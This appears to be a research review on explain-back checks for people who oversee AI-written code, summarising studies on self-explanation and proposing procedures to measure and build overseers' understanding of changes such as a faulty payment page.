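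Larger programs are probably different. Three participants told Oertel and colleagues that they saw little or no difference for such small tasks but expected one as the code grew. Coding agents can also write much more at once than chatbots, with less involvement from the user. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who built websites with a coding agent and people who used a chatbot. Chatbot users scored 96 percent at recognising their own code, while agent users scored about 59 percent. Agent users also did worse on all but one of the other kinds of question.

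A gate could therefore restore more understanding when an agent writes the code, but it would also be harder to use. Sankaranarayanan's participants explained six or seven pieces of code, each soon after asking for it. If an agent writes the whole application at once, a person has to explain far more code, little of which they specifically asked for.

### Explaining, or just slowing down?

The gate did at least three things: it delayed people, made them explain, and gave them feedback in the form of questions. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the delay may have contributed. The trial had no group that waited without explaining, or that read the grader's questions without answering them.

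People with the gate spent 36 minutes writing code, working to understand it or getting through the gate, while those with free AI spent 18.5 minutes writing code and working to understand it. Time at the gate accounts for most of the difference, but perhaps not all. After the first request to explain, participants knew that more would follow, and they may have read later pieces of code more carefully to prepare. If so, part of the benefit came from expecting to explain, as it did in the experiments on teaching.

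Delay alone doesn't seem to be enough to improve learning. Some of Shen and Tamkin's participants pasted the AI's code into their programs, while others typed it out by hand. Typing took longer, but the two groups had similar quiz scores. People can retype code without thinking about why it works. This comparison wasn't randomized, though, and each group had only nine people.

An obstacle other than having to explain AI output may help people learn. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in the right order. In the middle part of the experiment, some could ask a simulated AI for the correct position of one object. The researchers randomly assigned them to lose either a smaller or a larger number of points for each request. A third group had no AI.

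Everyone then solved puzzles without help. The three groups were equally accurate, but those who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for those who had paid more and 92 for those who had worked without AI. The higher price seems to have kept people faster later, although nobody had to explain anything.

Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help. Once they accounted for this, the number of requests made no difference. This is a correlation, so people who were improving anyway may have needed less help. But together with the results on typing, the finding suggests that an obstacle works when it gets people to reason for themselves. Explaining is one way to do this, though Sankaranarayanan's trial can't show that it is the best.

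### A trial without a clear gain

*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared several such obstacles directly. In the study, 82 students from a university course on data structures completed four programming tasks with AI-written code and then wrote two similar programs without AI. One group received the code with a written explanation and could use it right away. Each of the other seven groups had to do something with the code first.

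One of these seven groups had to explain the code. Each task had three to five short questions, and for each one the program highlighted the important part of the code it was about. A language model scored the answers and gave feedback. After three failed attempts, the program showed the correct answer, so people could get past a question without understanding the code.

None of the seven groups did significantly better on the later programs than the group that could use the code right away. The best-scoring group answered multiple-choice questions about what each step should do before seeing its line of code. These students averaged 58 percent, against 31.5 percent for those who could use the code right away, but with about ten people per group, even this difference could be due to chance. Explaining was not among the three techniques the researchers considered most promising. One student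 who had to explain said that the questions reached only "surface level knowledge" and helped with little bits of the code but not the whole.

A second study had 42 students, each of whom tried three methods. With one method, they predicted the values that the code would produce and then explained what that part of the code was for. With another, they described in their own words what the next step should do, and only then saw the code for it. With the third, they simply received the code and explanations of each line. Later they had to fill in missing lines in similar programs without AI:

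| Method | Average time on the task | Later score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Received the code and explanations | 8 minutes | 58% |
| Described each step before seeing its code | 14 minutes | 55% |
| Predicted values, then explained the code | 21 minutes | 64% |

The differences in the later scores could easily be due to chance. Both of the more demanding methods required students to put something into their own words, and one took nearly three times as long as receiving the code. Even if the 6-point gain were real, it would be disappointing for that much time.

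Describing each step in advance did at least bring students' confidence in their ability to write such code closer to their actual ability. In other experiments too, explaining has improved people's judgement of their own understanding without improving the understanding itself.

The gate probably helped so much more mainly because its questions matched the later test. Sankaranarayanan's participants had to restore one step that the gate had asked about repeatedly, while Kazemitabaar and colleagues' students had to write programs, which requires many details that a person can explain without remembering. Kazemitabaar and colleagues also gave their comparison groups ready-made explanations, and explaining has a smaller advantage over these than over nothing. But their groups were too small to rule out a useful benefit from explaining, and they calculated that they would have needed almost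 twice as many students.

Neither team tested professionals, who may find it easier to explain code but have less time to do it. Professionals may also be more inclined to cheat. In two pilot studies by Shen and Tamkin, some participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, about 35 percent in the first study and 25 percent in the second, which included a strict warning. An overseer who is tired of having to explain AI output might likewise have another AI write her explanations.

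### Explaining a chatbot's answer

Requiring explanations might also help people who use AI to learn about a subject. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, randomly assigned 85 people, mostly university students, to one of four chatbots:

- An ordinary chatbot gave complete answers.
- The self-explanation chatbot gave an answer, asked people to explain what they had understood, and responded to any mistakes.
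- The contrasting chatbot offered counterarguments and questions about plausible wrong answers.
- The guided-hints chatbot held back the solution and led people towards it step by step.

Participants used their chatbot to understand an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about coins and a balance scale. Some started with the concept and others with the puzzle. After each task, they rated their own understanding and answered an open question, and a researcher marked their answers.

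People who had explained the concept rated their understanding of it at 4.32 out of 5 and scored 2.36 out of 3. Users of the ordinary chatbot rated theirs higher, at 4.65, but scored only 1.90. When both scales are converted to 0–100, the people who explained rated themselves at 83 and scored 79, while the others rated themselves at 91 and scored 63. Ratings and scores aren't directly comparable, but the ordinary chatbot's users seem to have been much more overconfident. The paper describes the people who explained as underconfident, though on the converted scales they rated themselves slightly above their scores.

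The difference in scores had an effect size of 0.74, but it was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons ($p = 0.073$). The difference may well be real, since a study with about 21 people per group can easily miss a benefit of this size.

It is less clear that explaining caused this result. The ordinary chatbot gave one long answer, which some users complained was too detailed, while the other three usually kept theirs to a paragraph or two. These three also had buttons that produced summaries and quizzes. People in the self-explanation group gave only about one explanation per task, and some didn't realise that the request to explain was meant for them. A shorter answer or a quick quiz could have had as much effect as that single explanation.

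On the puzzle, guided hints did best, with an effect size of 1.14 over the ordinary chatbot ($p = 0.002$ after correction). Explaining had a smaller advantage of 0.70, which was again not significant. Guided hints may have done better because they got people to work out the steps, while the people who explained had already seen an answer. But the students who had to describe each step before seeing its code did something similar, and they learned no more than those who were simply given the code. Eleftheriou and colleagues tested people immediately after each task, so the lead from guided hints might have shrunk with time.

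## How should an explain-back check for overseers of AI be designed?

The design should depend on whether the check is meant to measure understanding or build it. Warnings, hints and second tries can help an overseer learn from explaining, but they make her answer a worse guide to what she understood beforehand. A check meant to do both should measure her understanding before offering this help.

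### What to ask

Bisra sorted the 69 pooled comparisons on self-explanation by what people had to do. The shop-page questions below are invented examples of each type:

| Request | Example | Number of comparisons | Effect size ($g$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain what a concept means | "What counts as an approval from the bank?" | 13 | 0.87 |
| Explain part of the material | "Explain these five lines." | 12 | 0.68 |
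| Justify someone else's decision | "Why did the AI make the page wait?" | 8 | 0.43 |
| Justify one's own decision | "Why did you approve the change?" | 20 | 0.42 |
| Choose an explanation from a list | "Is the reason (a), (b) or (c)?" | 2 | 0.24 |
| Comment on one's own planning or performance | "How did you go about reviewing it?" | 3 | 0.19 |

The true effects in the last two rows could be zero. The rest of the ranking is less certain than it looks, because the figures come from different experiments. Differences in subject, the learners' ages and what the comparison group did could all have affected the order. In Bisra's follow-up tests, explaining a concept worked better than commenting on one's own performance. This was the only reliable difference between types of explanation, apart from a result that depended on a single experiment.

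A colleague should therefore ask the overseer about the change itself, not about how they reviewed it. The colleague can also ask the overseer to justify a decision. The lower figures for justification are no reason to avoid this, because these experiments measured learning. Having to justify each decision did help students reject an AI's bad suggestions.

The question can be general ("Explain this change") or specific ("Explain what happens after the bank replies"). The pooled effects were 0.68 for general requests and 0.51 for specific ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Bisra's experiment, people did better on short-answer questions after general requests than after specific ones. But in the trial with the gate, specific questions about state updates probably helped people find a state-update bug. It seems sensible to start with a general question, which shows what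 the overseer thinks of unprompted, and then ask about the failure that would do the most damage.

### Help with explaining

Many experimenters give people help with explaining, which educators call scaffolding. In about half of the studies in the meta-analysis of mathematics experiments, people were either trained beforehand or given a structure for their answers, such as a half-finished explanation to complete. Explaining improved people's understanding of concepts more in these studies than in the others, but scaffolding made no reliable difference to how well people carried out procedures or adapted them to new problems.

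The training can be simple. Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) taught mathematics undergraduates to explain each line of a proof using earlier lines or their own knowledge. These students later understood two proofs better than students without the training. An overseer could practise the same way on an old change with a known fault.

A half-finished explanation of the shop page might read: "If the bank ___, the customer would ___." The overseer can see from this that the bank's reply matters, so the prompt can help build understanding but would spoil a measurement of it. It is less clear whether choosing from a list of explanations would help. Some of the mathematics studies used such lists, but Bisra's two multiple-choice comparisons showed no reliable benefit.

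Experts may gain less from explaining than novices. Lachner and colleagues describe an experiment in which students taught worked examples about electric circuits. Teaching improved transfer for students who knew little about ideas such as voltage and resistance, but not for those who knew more. The benefit didn't appear in later experiments with the same materials. People who know almost nothing may not gain either, as with the students who tried to explain endocarditis. A manager could therefore require explanations mainly when overseers review unfamiliar parts of a program, but this is a guess from research on students.

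### When to ask and how to respond

Explaining partway through seems to work better than explaining at the end. In *Timing Matters! Explaining Between Study Phases Enhances Students' Learning* (Lachner, Backfisch and colleagues, 2020), students remembered more about combustion engines when they explained between two study periods than when they explained after both. A second experiment, with 126 students, showed the same tendency both for explaining and for recalling. Neither experiment showed a benefit for transfer.

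The pooled experiments don't show this advantage for asking during study. Requests to explain during study had an average effect of 0.52, and requests afterwards had an effect of 0.57. But the two experiments on combustion engines are better evidence because they compared the timings directly. For the shop page, a colleague could ask for an explanation after the overseer has read how the page contacts the bank and before she reads how it displays the message.

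Feedback can help if it shows people the gaps in their explanation. Lachner and colleagues had 61 students write an explanation of how solar panels work and then revise it. The researchers told everyone to look for missing links between ideas. Some students also saw a computer-drawn map of their own explanation, in which unconnected ideas appeared as separate fragments. These students did better on transfer questions, and the better connections in their explanations statistically accounted for the difference.

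The map showed students that a link was missing but didn't supply it. A colleague could do the same by telling the overseer, "You've mentioned the bank's reply and the message, but not how the page gets from one to the other." Saying "You forgot refused cards" would give her the answer. A summary of later research by the German research funder DFG recommends specific, detailed feedback, but notes that combining it with training in how to explain can reduce the benefit.

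Asking again after a poor explanation may not be enough. *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), Clearing House Unterricht's summary for teachers, gives Bisra's average effects as 0.59 when researchers asked again after a poor explanation, 0.61 when they only verified that people had explained, and 0.41 when nobody verified this. These differences could be due to chance.

### Speaking or writing

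The evidence slightly favours spoken explanations over written ones. Lachner, Ly and Nueckles (2018), in *Providing Written or Oral Explanations?*, had 48 students explain combustion engines to an imaginary student. Those who spoke did better on transfer questions than those who wrote ($d = 0.67$), apparently because they added more examples and connections of their own. With so few students, the true advantage could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.25. Jacob and colleagues found a smaller advantage with a difficult text ($d = 0.32$) and none with an easy one.

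Lachner (2021) pooled 18 experiments on explaining to an imaginary student. Compared with activities such as restudying or recalling, spoken explanations improved knowledge of concepts by 0.34, while written ones made no reliable difference ($-0.07$). The pooled results therefore support speaking for learning concepts, but not for transfer, where the experiment with 48 students had found an advantage but the pooled results showed no reliable difference between speaking and writing.

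Speaking also lets a colleague ask follow-up questions. But an overseer working in a second language may explain better in writing, so the colleague should let the overseer choose if possible. A large audience is probably a bad idea, because in another experiment, students who taught on video for four people did about as well on later tests as those who taught for one, but with much more mental effort.

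### A procedure for measuring

Suppose a colleague wants to know how well an overseer understands the change to the shop page when she is about to approve it. He could proceed as follows:

| Step | What the colleague does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads and runs the code, then writes down what a good answer must contain | Inference from research on grading |
| 2 | Lets the overseer review the change without warning her that he will ask about it | Trials in which people who taught without warning learned almost nothing from it |
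| 3 | Stops her just before she approves, and hides the code and the AI's summary | Inference: she can't work out the answer from the code or copy it |
| 4 | Asks her once to explain what the change does and why, without giving hints | Inference: hints and retries make a pass harder to interpret |
| 5 | Describes a new case and asks her to predict what will happen | Correlations: explaining and predicting together were a better guide to skill than either alone |
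| 6 | Marks the two answers separately against what he wrote down | Inference from research on grading |

Suppose the AI has written the faulty version, which waits for the bank's reply but never reads it. The colleague decides to give one point each for explaining that the bank can refuse a card, that a customer who doesn't know this may wait for a parcel that never comes, and that the code accepts any reply. In the new case, the bank replies that it needs another day to check the payment, and the faulty page will still show "order placed".

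Measuring the overseer's understanding takes two people's time, because the colleague has to understand the change before he can mark the answers, so it makes more sense for a sample of changes than for all of them. If the colleague finds a fault while preparing, he must make sure the change can't go live during the check, even if the overseer approves it.

### A procedure for building

To build her understanding, he should do several things differently:

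| Step | What the colleague does | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tells the overseer before she reads the change that she will have to explain it | Trials, though in the main comparison different studies gave a warning |
| 2 | Leaves the code visible but hides the AI's summary | Some trials for keeping the source visible; inference for hiding the summary |
| 3 | Asks her to explain each part aloud before she reads the next | Trials, with mixed results |
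| 4 | Asks how a customer with a refused card could still see "order placed" | Mostly inference from experiments on bias |
| 5 | Points out gaps in her explanation without filling them | A trial with 61 students |
| 6 | Lets her reread the code and try again with a different question | Inference |
| 7 | Has her try a payment with a card the bank will refuse before she decides | Inference |

Nobody seems to have tested either procedure as a whole. Nearly all the trials involved students, so even the best-supported steps may work differently for professionals.

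### Measuring first

If the colleague wants to use both procedures on the same change, he should finish measuring the overseer's understanding before he starts building it. The overseer reviews the faulty change as usual, and he stops her before she approves it. She explains from memory: "It waits for the bank, so a customer with a refused card doesn't think they've bought something and wait for the parcel."

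This is worth two of the three points. When asked what happens if the bank needs another day, she wrongly predicts that the page will keep waiting. The colleague records both results and doesn't correct her yet.

He then shows her the code and tells her she will have to explain each part. When they reach the part that handles the bank's reply, he asks how a customer with a refused card could still see "order placed". She looks for the line that checks the reply, finds that there isn't one, and rejects the change after trying a refused card to make sure.

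Her first result stands because it shows she was about to approve a change without understanding a serious fault in it. The second procedure shows she now understands the change well enough to decide. If he had reversed the order, she would have found the fault before he measured anything, and her correct prediction would have been little evidence of how she normally reviews changes.

A manager who wants to know how overseers review changes when they've had no warning of a check should measure a sample before introducing the second procedure, because after that everyone knows that a check may come.

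### Explanations written by another AI

An overseer who has to submit a written explanation of a change can ask another AI to write it. In the earlier example with 100 reviewers, 51 people understood the change and passed, while 14 passed without understanding it. Suppose that half of the 40 who don't understand the change submit an AI's explanation, and that these explanations always pass. Those 20 pass, along with 7 of the other 20. The chance that someone who passes understands the change then falls from 78 to 65 percent, not much above the 60 percent the colleague could have assumed without a check.

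A live conversation is a better safeguard than stricter grading, especially if each question depends on the overseer's last answer. If she says that the page "handles" a refusal, her colleague can ask what the customer sees when that happens. On a video call she could still read answers from another window, so for important changes her colleague might meet her in person or have her share her whole screen.

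The designer of the check could also make cheating less tempting. If a poor answer counts against the overseer, she has a reason to use an AI to answer. She has less to gain from cheating if a poor answer only gets her more time with the code and some help, as in teach-back.

She can ask AI as many questions as she likes while she studies the change, and then explain the change without it. The colleague could also give her an AI's explanation of how the page should work and ask where the code differs from it. To answer, she would have to compare the two and identify the missing check, instead of producing a polished paragraph. She would need to answer this question without AI too, because another AI may be able to find the difference. These suggestions are all inferences.

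### Outputs too large to explain

Some AI outputs are too large for anyone to explain completely. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes about half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

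Suppose an AI rebuilds the shop's whole ordering system in 60 parts, each about as large as the change to the payment page. In the trial with the gate, people took roughly two minutes to explain each piece of code. At that rate, explaining all 60 parts would take about two hours, plus reading time. Instead, once the overseer has read everything, the colleague could pick ten parts at random and ask her to explain only those.

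If she explains all ten parts well, she probably understands most of the system. Someone who understood only 45 of the 60 parts would do this only about 4 percent of the time, assuming the check never passes a person who doesn't understand a part. A real check would sometimes make that mistake, so ten good explanations would be weaker evidence.

But the sample is weak evidence about whether the system contains a serious fault. If exactly one of the 60 parts is faulty, the chance that it is among the ten is 17 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of including it, the colleague would have to ask about 57 parts. Even then, the overseer might explain the faulty part without noticing the fault.

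Larger outputs make this problem worse. METR also found that the length of task models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months on its tests, which mostly involve software. If the ordering system had 120 parts, ten explanations would still give almost as good an estimate of the share she understood, but if only one part were faulty, the chance that the ten included it would fall to 8 percent.

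The colleague should therefore choose some parts where a fault would do the most harm, such as those that handle payments, refunds and customers' addresses. He should also choose a few at random, because overseers may otherwise learn to read only the dangerous parts. He can judge how well the overseer understands the rest only from the random parts, so he should keep the two sets of results separate.

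An overseer who explains parts one at a time can also miss faults in how they work together. One part of the system might mark an order as "paid" when the customer clicks the button, while another sends out every order marked "paid". She could explain both parts correctly without noticing that the shop will send goods to customers whose cards the bank has refused. She should therefore also follow one order from the click to the parcel, then do the same for an order whose card is refused. If she can't follow an order through the whole system, the manager could ask the AI to deliver the work in smaller stages, so that she can explain and test each one before the AI adds the next.
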